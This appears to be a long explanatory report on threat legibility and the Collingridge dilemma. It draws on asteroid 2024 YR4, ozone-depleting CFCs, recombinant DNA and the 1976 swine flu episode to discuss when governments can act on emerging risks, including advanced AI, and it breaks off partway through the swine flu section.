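# Threat legibility and the timing of governance responses to emerging technologies

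## What makes a threat legible, and to whom?

Threat legibility is the extent to which the people who must respond to a danger can state its cause, source, scale and timing, say what could prevent it, and check what others tell them about it. Governments, companies and international bodies often act on dangers they only half understand, but they act more readily when someone can explain a danger in terms they can follow and verify. Hardly anyone knows early on what harm a new technology will do, and by the time the harm is plain, the technology is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. The problem is acute for advanced AI because some of the harms researchers fear have no precedent, and well-informed people disagree about how plausible they are.

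The idea breaks down into six questions:

- By what mechanism would the harm happen?
- From what source would it come: which object, substance, group or system?
- How large would it be?
- How soon could it happen?
- On what evidence do the claims rest, and can anyone besides the claimant check it?
- With what remedy could someone prevent or reduce the harm?

This list is original to this report and works as a checklist. Nobody has a formula for combining the answers, and a full answer on size does not make up for having no answer on mechanism.

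### From tax rolls to risks

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for the quality that lets a state see and administer a society. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) argues that officials in early states knew little about who their subjects were, what land they held or what it yielded. States therefore imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers, which eventually let tax collectors assess villages they had never visited.

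James C. Scott was also wary of legibility. One of his main cases is German scientific forestry, in which foresters measured a forest only by its timber yield and then replanted it to match, in even rows of a single species. The first generation of trees did well, but later ones did badly because the undergrowth and soil life that the foresters hadn't counted had been keeping the forest healthy. Similarly, a threat is always legible to someone in particular, for some purpose, and a neat description of it can leave out the thing that does the damage.

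Two writers on AI have since applied the word to dangers. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) calls a cost legible if buyers can see it, and Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, calls an unsolved problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it.

A legible threat may be very unlikely. At the height of the asteroid scare described below, astronomers could describe in detail an object that had about a 97% chance of missing Earth. A legible threat may also be small, as when an engineer can predict which one street will flood and how deep the water will be. Public attention doesn't necessarily follow legibility, since people can worry for years about a threat nobody can specify and ignore one that specialists have documented thoroughly. Leaders who fully understand a danger may still decide to accept it.

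### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed Earth two days before. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Todd Borzych's 2025 review for NASA, three monitoring centres (one in California and two in Italy) soon calculated that it had about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The estimate then rose for weeks and passed 1% on 27 January 2025.

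That number had consequences because two international bodies had agreed on it years earlier. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, brings together observatories and orbit modellers. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, considers what spacecraft could do. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) ties three actions to three sets of conditions:

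| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | above 1% | above 10 m | any |
| Planning for emergencies on the ground begins | above 10% | above 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning mission options | above 1% | above 50 m | within 50 years |

The two bodies settled on 1% as a compromise between raising needless alarm and warning too late.

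IAWN's notice *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage as far as 50 km from the impact. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. IAWN also told governments when they would learn more. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until early April 2025, and then not again until June 2028. IAWN forecast that by April its estimate of the chance might reach a couple of tens of percent, but would more likely fall back below 1%.

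This was the network's first formal warning, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs sent it on to national delegations. The committee decided in advance to write again if the chance of impact passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid went out of view. SMPAG judged it too early to start work on missions. The asteroid's estimated size range extended both above and below SMPAG's 50-metre threshold, so even precise thresholds left room for judgement.

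The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the same day ESA (2025) gave 2.8% from its own calculation. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put it at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. IAWN dates the fall below 1% to 21 February, and Borzych dates it to 20 February. The decisive observations came after the full moon had stopped all observing for a week. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) credit most of them to some of the largest ground-based telescopes.

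A rise followed by a collapse is normal for such estimates, though it looks like a change of mind. The estimate changes as astronomers learn more about the asteroid's path, while the path itself stays the same. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will be somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long that includes Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 32 widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If further measurements shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero. The real calculation does not treat all positions as equally likely, but the logic is the same.

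Officials could answer the six questions about as well as is ever possible. They had a mechanism, a single source, a range for the size and an exact date. Their evidence came from dozens of observatories, and three centres had analysed it separately. Their weakest answer concerned the remedy. Orbits are also unusually easy to predict, since the physics is settled and an asteroid does not react to anyone's plans.

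### Who could read it

Even here, understanding was patchy. Borzych reports that the astronomer who first received and reported the detection did not know the object was unusual until mid-January. A new US administration took office on 20 January, a week before the estimate crossed 1%, and its staff did not know the notification procedures. The public was most likely to be misled by the rising number. Detlef Koschny, the chair of SMPAG, told Scientific American that he was not worried for the time being, and explained that the chance goes up as the uncertainty shrinks. Specialists expect that rise, but a voter who sees 1.3% become 3.1% in three weeks could reasonably conclude that the danger is growing.

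One reason SMPAG gives for the 1% threshold is that individuals and governments can understand such a figure. It also asked for a plan to explain false alarms to the public. This is legibility in Scott's sense, where somebody has to put the facts into a form that outsiders can read, and that work takes years. A minister in January 2025 did not need to understand orbital mechanics, because the thresholds, the notices and the chain of responsible bodies already existed.

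A threat is legible to markets when it affects costs. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm immediately and can see it, as with air crashes, and poorly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes. A toxicologist may therefore recognize a threat from a product when a shareholder does not.

Specialists can be wrong too, which is why the definition includes checking. Nielsen gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one of the device's two lithium isotopes would stay inert. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. In 1946, physicists had calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and they were right. An outsider in 1953 would have had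 no obvious way to tell which reasoning was sound.

### The same questions for a vaguer threat

Nielsen's main worry, by contrast, is that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) will speed up science so much that someone finds a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap, simple technology that could end humanity.

| Question | Asteroid 2024 YR4, January 2025 | A "recipe for ruin" |
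|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Blast from an impact or explosion in the air | Unknown until someone finds it |
| Source | One object on a measured orbit | Anyone able to discover or copy the recipe |
| Size | Severe damage up to 50 km away | At worst, human extinction |
| Timing | 22 December 2032 | No date |
| Evidence | Telescope observations and three sets of calculations | Historical precedents and expert intuition |
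| Remedy | Evacuation, possibly a space mission | No agreed programme |

Only the row on size has a definite entry for the recipe, because that entry is part of the definition. Nielsen considers the discovery of such recipes very likely. He concedes that others have very different intuitions, depending heavily on their professional background, and direct observation can't settle the dispute.

A government can conclude very little from a column like that about whether the danger is real, because a vague description fits a real danger that nobody has worked out yet just as well as an imaginary one. The blanks do show that the asteroid procedure would fail here, since a rule that triggers work at a 1% chance can't be applied when nobody can calculate the chance.

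### Lead time and the point of no return

Understanding takes time, and so does acting on it. Lead time is the time a response needs from the first decision to full effect, including design, approval and construction. The point of no return is the moment after which that response can no longer prevent the harm. Together they give a deadline:

latest start = point of no return − lead time

If a response takes five years and must be in place by 2032 to be useful, work must begin by 2027, regardless of how much is known by then. Waiting for better evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives before that deadline for starting.

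After observations showed that asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer posed a significant threat to Earth, a collision with the Moon remained possible. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7% in February 2025, and it later rose to 4.3%. An impact would not have harmed people on the ground, but the debris might have endangered astronauts and satellites.

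In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) worked out what a mission could do about the asteroid, and when. To avoid breaking it up, they limited the change in its speed to less than a tenth of its escape velocity, or about 0.34 cm per second for an asteroid of middling mass. In the worst case, the change needed to deflect it was 0.22 cm per second in November 2028, passed the safe limit at the start of March 2029, and reached 310 cm per second about fifty days before impact. If the asteroid was on course for the edge of the Moon, a much smaller change would be enough, and it would stay within the limit until mid-July 2031. The last date for a safe deflection therefore depended on facts that astronomers did not expect to have before 2028. The asteroid's mass was also uncertain, by a factor of about fourteen.

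Barbee and colleagues concluded that deflecting the asteroid was impractical but that smashing it into small, scattered fragments looked feasible. A spacecraft built to ram it could launch between April 2030 and April 2032. If April 2032 was the last chance, a spacecraft that took three years to build could be started as late as April 2029, after the asteroid came back into view in June 2028. One that took five years had to be started by April 2027, fourteen months before anyone could observe the asteroid again. The best scouting missions left even less time, about three years from the study to a launch in late 2028. heise online's *Possible asteroid impact on the moon could still be prevented* concluded that preparations would have to begin before anyone knew whether the collision would happen.

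In the end nobody had to choose, because new data showed that the asteroid would miss the Moon. *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that two astronomers, Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit, saw a chance to find the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. Their search produced the evidence more than two years ahead of schedule. NASA (2026) used their data to rule out a lunar impact and predict a pass 21,200 km above the surface. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives a diameter of about 61 metres and excludes any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

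A government worried about a recipe for ruin cannot calculate when it must start work on a defence. The point of no return might be the day somebody publishes the recipe, and the lead time for a defence depends on what the recipe turns out to be. The deadline still exists, but the government has no way of knowing whether it has passed. If the defence takes ten years and the discovery is nine years away, the government is already a year late.

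## Why does knowledge of a technology's harms often arrive after control has weakened?

Most of a new technology's effects on society do not exist until large numbers of people use it, so nobody can observe them in advance the way astronomers observed asteroid 2024 YR4. Wide use produces evidence of these effects, but it also gives people reasons to keep the technology as it is. David Collingridge named this problem the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

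### Collingridge's argument

According to the summary in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that it does or will do harm and being able to change the technology. The dilemma is that these conditions are seldom met at the same time.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Chesterman recalls in *When to Regulate AI* (2023) that a Royal Commission of 1906 studied the dangers of motor vehicles on British roads and concluded that the chief one was dust. That was reasonable at the time, because a single car on a dirt road raises a visible cloud, while smog appears only once a city is full of cars. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related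 carbon dioxide emissions.

Scale is one reason effects show up late. Another is that a young technology can still turn into many different products, and its effects depend on which ones people buy, how they use them and how they rearrange their lives around them. An engineer in 1908 could have measured a car's exhaust, but he could not have measured how many people would eventually drive or how far from work they would choose to live.

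By the time the harms are obvious, the technology has become entrenched. Other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Users have formed habits, and the companies and workers whose income depends on the technology will defend it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) highlights further obstacles that Collingridge described and later writers mostly ignore. Firms or countries may all compete to improve the same design and stop looking at alternatives. The experts who know most about a technology often work for organisations that have committed to it. Large projects with long construction times and specialised infrastructure are also very expensive to correct.

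Planners can entrench a technology without meaning to. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners forecast high demand to avoid shortages, then build power stations to match. Consumers use more energy because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct and saving energy seem like the riskier choice.

### Why he preferred correction to prediction

Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to look for ways to keep technologies easy to change. Most people who want to escape it try to predict better, which he thought hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and argued that people decide about a new technology in ignorance, because they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning that if one turns out to be wrong, people discover the mistake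 quickly and cheaply, the damage is small, and they can undo the decision without much expense.

This favours small units over large ones and low fixed costs over heavy initial investment. Suppose a utility expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity in ten years. It can build one large power station or add two 50-megawatt plants a year. If it learns in the fifth year that half the capacity will do, it can stop after ten small plants. If it had chosen the large station, it would own a half-finished building twice the size it needs. The small plants may well cost more per megawatt, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility has a cost. Economists also study this trade-off in formal models of reversible choices.

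Croy objects that nobody can decide how much flexibility to aim for without making the sort of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. A car maker in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because neither the foresight nor the means existed. Speed also sometimes matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system alone. A planner needs no forecast to see that a dam takes years to build and cannot be moved. But this only ranks the options by how easily they can be reversed. Croy is right that it does not show that the most reversible option is worth what must be given up for it.

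Croy thinks that knowledge comes in degrees, and that developers can use what they know while making sure that at least some of the options they pursue are easy to correct. People in 1990, for example, knew more about the electric car than people in 1908 had known about the car. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), add that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". They worry that his criteria, taken seriously, could put an end to new technologies.

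### The pacing problem

Slow lawmaking makes matters worse. Legal scholars call this the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The writer Larry Downes stated it as a law in 2009: technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, gives three causes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front. Inventors combine existing technologies into new ones at a growing rate, users quickly adopt each new tool and expect a better one, and governments have become less able to adapt.

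The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem are closely related but need different remedies. Thierer treats them as one, calling the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on its social causes and an implied remedy. Ignorance of a harm delays the decision to respond, while slow lawmaking lengthens the time a response takes once it has begun. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but in 1906 it would still have legislated against dust. A parliament can also know all about a harm and take ten years to act.

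Governments are slow to revise rules as well as to make them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how procedural requirements on American agencies have piled up until officials avoid making or updating rules at all, and the law goes out of date. Rivalry between countries is another obstacle. *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (Shen, 2026) argues that states competing for advantage in AI have adopted export controls, subsidies and security reviews that distort what they might learn from one another's regulations.

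### Parson's two conditions

In Collingridge's account, knowledge and control both depend on the technology's age. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, separates them in his UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He uses "knowledge conditions" to mean what people know about a risk, the activities and mechanisms behind it, and what an intervention would do. Control conditions are the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support that an intervention requires. Either can be good when the other is poor, whatever the technology's age.

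Parson looked back over about forty years of mainly environmental, health and safety risks and found three types that societies had managed fairly well and three that gave them trouble. In rough terms:

| Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Workable | Pollution from burning fuel |
| System with precaution built in | Poor | Good | Civil nuclear power |
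| Risk from research itself | Very poor | Very good | Particle colliders |
| Newly identified mechanism of harm | Poor at first | Poor at first | Smog from car exhaust |
| Risk driven by social response | Poor | Poor | Smartphones |
| Weakly defined technology | Very poor | Very poor | Artificial intelligence |

He does not offer this as a full classification, and the types overlap.

A new technology can do harm in a familiar way. Chemists can predict much of what a new engine will emit because they understand combustion. Most of the big successes in Parson's review are like this. Control still came late, since countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. But the case for regulation became easier to win as traffic grew and engineers showed that the necessary changes were feasible at moderate cost. Parson counts this as success only if the environment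 can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

Nuclear power is a more surprising success, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma at its strongest. Serious accidents are rare and have complex causes, so operators learn about them slowly. But the conditions for control are unusually good. There are few plants, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Engineers can add several independent layers of protection without fully understanding how a reactor might fail.

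Parson supports this with death tolls. The projected number of deaths from radiation released at Three Mile Island in 1979 is zero. For the public around Fukushima in 2011 it rounds to zero, although the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. The 1986 Chernobyl accident soon killed roughly 35 people, and Parson uses a projection of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He does not count the disposal of high-level waste or the diversion of nuclear material to weapons as part of the success, because controls on them are weaker.

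Experts sometimes disagree about whether research poses any risk at all. Before new particle accelerators opened at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts wanted to assess whether colliding heavy nuclei could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others called the idea extremely implausible or impossible. Comparisons with better-known processes gave only a very weak upper limit on the probability of such a disaster. Control was comparatively easy, because the experiments could take place only at two enormous facilities and specialists could debate the risk while these were still being built. Parson places early research on recombinant DNA in the same group.

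### Where control comes hardest

In the difficult cases, scientists often discover a new way in which an established product does harm. In the 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit found that car exhaust was producing the smog in Los Angeles, when the city was already full of cars. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer came to light in the same way. Other scientists have honest doubts about such discoveries, companies with money at stake add their own, and regulators may lack the legal authority to act. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

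Cars therefore belong in two rows of the table. Their exhaust was a scientific surprise in the 1950s but later became fairly routine to regulate. Research can evidently move a risk from the hard group to the easy one, though here it took decades.

Smartphones are hard to control for a different reason. The danger comes from what people do with them, such as reading messages while driving, and inspecting the handset would not reveal it. Regulators then have to control behaviour, which is harder to monitor than a factory, and doing so raises questions of personal liberty. Parson compares this with past attempts to reduce the risks from firearms.

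He puts artificial intelligence among the weakly defined technologies, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and several others. Each name covers many activities with different risks. People end up arguing about the name, and a rule written for all these activities may restrict harmless work while missing dangerous work. Researchers easily got around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

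Parson was writing in about 2016, before chatbots came into general use. Legislators can now target a narrower category, such as frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This makes it easier to define what to regulate, but helps much less with knowing what harms it could cause, because people can use a general-purpose model in ways its makers never considered.

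### Speculating earlier, and controlling earlier

Parson has a proposal for each condition. To improve knowledge, he would let risk assessors speculate in a disciplined way. They would consider dangers that have not passed the usual scientific tests, ask how people might want to use a new capability, and state how uncertain they are, in numbers if possible. They would try to map the ways harm could occur and set limits on what is plausible, without claiming to establish new facts. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) similarly proposes studying, as early as possible, the different futures a technology might bring.

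To improve control, he would have governments act earlier and accept that they will sometimes restrict too much. They might limit research likely to produce dangerous capabilities that are hard to contain, or forbid particular uses in advance. His example is a gene-editing kit that hobbyists could already buy for about $200. Once thousands of people have such a tool, he sees only two broad choices, intervening earlier in research and development or hoping for the best.

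Since officials would be acting on limited knowledge, they would need to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learned more, much as advocates of adaptive regulation recommend. This extends Collingridge's idea that technologies should be easy to correct to the rules that govern them. Parson would also give technical bodies more power, including some power to decide what the rules cover. He admits that this would take decisions away from elected legislatures and raise hard questions about accountability and how regulated parties could appeal.

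### How well does the dilemma hold up?

Societies have controlled some technologies effectively. Parson notes that air travel has become very safe, and that rich countries have cut many kinds of pollution while their economies grew. These examples refute the strongest form of the dilemma, which implies that societies can never control technology effectively because they always know too little or act too late. Collingridge did not hold this extreme view, and spent much of his work on ways around the problem.

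Some of the successes are weaker evidence than others. Parson concedes that the good outcomes in the research cases may have been a matter of "simply being lucky", with the expert reviews serving as a kind of ritual. When he wrote, two of his three risky lines of research had gone ahead without disaster, and the third, work on making certain flu viruses more transmissible, was under a funding moratorium in the United States. If each of the first two had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been an 81% chance that both ended well. Aviation is better evidence because its long record of small failures shows whether the safeguards work.

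*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that the Collingridge dilemma describes a problem of timing without explaining its cause, and puts more weight on how knowledge is scattered among people in different roles. Collingridge was aware of a similar problem. Genus and Stirling retell his example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose dominance of the field led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Independent research might have corrected that error, but waiting for more use of lead would not have.

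Genus and Stirling think that scholars of "responsible innovation", a movement to bring social concerns into research early, often cite Collingridge but read him shallowly. In their reading, his argument is about power as well as timing. He wanted decisions made in small steps, a variety of technical options, open criticism of experts and a say for people usually left out of such decisions. They also say that he never explains how to identify the people a technology will affect or how to give them real influence, and that his small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change that need fast, large-scale action.

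Catastrophic risks pose a similar difficulty. People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can still change course. If the first serious error would make that impossible, a system for finding and fixing errors has to prevent it by other means, which again requires the prediction that Collingridge hoped to avoid.

### Thierer's objection

Thierer thinks the dilemma leads people towards the wrong policy. He reads it as implying that governments should control technologies early, which many scholars take to mean the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that an innovation is harmless before proceeding. He complains that these scholars rarely say exactly what governments should do. He also rejects the assumption that societies are helpless once a technology has spread, arguing that people and institutions adapt and "muddle through", as they have before.

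Precaution also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody sees the inventions that never appeared. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer asks what would have happened if officials had told captains never to leave port. He argues that pre-emptive rules keep new firms out and raise compliance costs. Dickinson adds that lawmakers know no more than anyone else about where a technology is going and have to guess, often with help from the large companies they mean to regulate. He would rely mostly on general laws against fraud and injury. Chesterman's example of stem-cell research supports both arguments. After the United States limited this research in 2001, American researchers in the field fell behind those abroad.

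Thierer misreads Collingridge. Collingridge distrusted early prediction, so he had little basis for recommending bans that relied on it. The phrase "muddling through" is in fact associated with the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whom Genus and Stirling name as a particularly strong influence on Collingridge. Thierer and Collingridge both favor trial and error, but Collingridge worried much more about how serious the errors become.

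The objection is stronger as an argument about policy, because precaution gives officials little guidance when nobody knows what the danger is. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, accept this in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They reply that governments can avoid heavy regulation for now and still build the expertise and legal powers they may need. This takes so long, they argue, that waiting for certainty could leave too little time. General law also has limits, since a court can order a company to pay for an injury only after someone has suffered it, traced its cause and found a defendant able to pay.

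Thierer has since applied his view to AI in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), which urged the US Congress to adopt a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation. Richards drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee against a federal override of state AI laws, Richards argued that it is reckless to stop states from responding if nobody yet knows what harm AI will do.

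The disagreement depends largely on whether bad laws or bad technologies are harder to undo. Dickinson describes agencies that seldom revise their rules, which is a problem for Parson because the option to loosen controls does little good if officials never use it. A moratorium also has a weakness, since lawmakers would learn mostly from the spread of AI into ordinary use, and by the time the moratorium ended, companies and users would have more reason to resist whatever changes the evidence supported.

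## How well did institutions understand past threats when they acted?

Governments have often had to decide how to respond to a danger before scientists finished explaining it. In the 1970s and 1980s they faced three dangers that nobody fully understood: gases that might destroy the ozone layer, experiments that moved genes between species, and a new strain of flu in an American army camp. In each case, someone took serious precautions within four years of the first alarm. Doctors knew far more about asbestos, which had been harming workers since the nineteenth century, but Britain did not ban it until a hundred years after the first official warning there.

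### Ozone: acting on a calculation

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that replaced the flammable and poisonous refrigerants of the early twentieth century. They were also ideal propellants for aerosol cans, and Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts annual sales of such cans at 2.3 billion by 1968. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after they are released. Hardly anything breaks them down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, forming chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to destroy more ozone. According to CHISE's encyclopedia entry *Ozone depletion*, one chlorine atom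 could repeat this cycle for as long as two years if nothing interrupted it. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so losing it would mean more skin cancer, among other harms.

Molina and Rowland estimated that the two main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If emissions continued at the 1972 rate, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. The gases also take years to rise, so they warned that any damage would keep growing for some time after it was first detected.

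The case against CFCs rested on calculations. Nobody had measured a loss of ozone, and manufacturers emphasized this. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences accepted the basic chemistry from 1976, but their forecasts of the eventual ozone loss went from roughly 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979 and then 2 to 4% in 1984.

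Governments first restricted the use of CFCs that people could most easily give up. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada introduced similar bans around the same time. Pump sprays and other propellants were already on sale, and many Americans had already stopped buying the cans. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foams and solvents, where their use kept growing.

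In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine reacting on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, while others suspected changes in air currents or the solar cycle. Molina and Rowland's 1974 calculations had covered only reactions between gases, and the two chemists had admitted that scientists knew next to nothing about reactions on particles.

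Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. That day, a NASA research aircraft flew into the hole and recorded ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced the expedition's first results about two weeks later, and in March 1988 an international panel concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was the main cause. Within days, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

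The protocol was possible partly because a small group of chemical firms produced most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. Governments could track the factories' output, which is much simpler than policing refrigerators. CFCs also made up only a small part of DuPont's revenue, and the large producers could expect to sell the replacements.

Substitutes for the remaining uses still had to be developed. DuPont had scaled back its search for them around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. That year it said replacements could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. If governments had insisted on a finished substitute before acting, they might have waited a long time, because firms had little reason to develop one unless they expected regulation.

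The original terms of the 1987 Montreal Protocol were too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. They required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. But the protocol also required its members to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, starting in 1990. A large majority could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits would bind every member without further ratification. The negotiators therefore needed to know in 1987 only that CFC use had to fall, not by how much. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline to 1996. Scientists working for the United Nations now expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

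### Recombinant DNA: restraint against a conjecture

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. When the technique became practical in the early 1970s, some biologists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. They could describe how such an accident might happen, but they had no example of one and no way to estimate its likelihood.

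Researchers raised the alarm themselves. Participants at a scientific meeting in June 1973 had their chairs write to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended in 1974 a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory body at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and an international conference. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

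About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle of matching the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Since the risk estimates were little more than informed guesses, the precautions would be strict at first and change as researchers learned more.

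The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They banned some experiments outright and assigned the rest to containment levels. Critics attacked the guidelines from both sides. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that scientists were taking an irreversible risk with living things, while James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium, came to regret it as needless. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. Members of Congress introduced several bills, none of which became law.

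Later evidence was reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli survived poorly in human intestines. To test the feared accident, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and the bacteria almost never caused an infection. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

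Institutions restricted recombinant DNA research when they knew almost nothing about the size of the danger, and loosened the rules once they knew more. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why control was so easy. Public agencies paid for most of the research and could attach conditions to the money, and the researchers belonged to a small, close-knit community. Researchers also gave up little, since the moratorium lasted only about seven months. Companies had little at stake yet, although that was changing fast. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976. A moratorium proposed in 1980 would have met far more resistance.

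The organisers of Asilomar kept the problem manageable by concentrating on laboratory accidents, which biologists could analyse and laboratory rules could reduce. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings largely off the agenda, so Asilomar did not test whether voluntary restraint would work on those subjects. Voluntary restraint later failed to prevent human gene editing. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) notes that in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite a broad scientific consensus that nobody should attempt this yet.

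### Swine flu: a decision with no second look

In January 1976 army recruits training at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill with respiratory infections. Most had that winter's ordinary flu. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a different virus, swine flu, in samples from four men, one of whom had died after going on an overnight hike while sick.

Experts had several reasons to worry. Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then in circulation, and leading specialists assumed that such a change always led to a pandemic. They thought these changes happened roughly once a decade, and the last had been in 1968.

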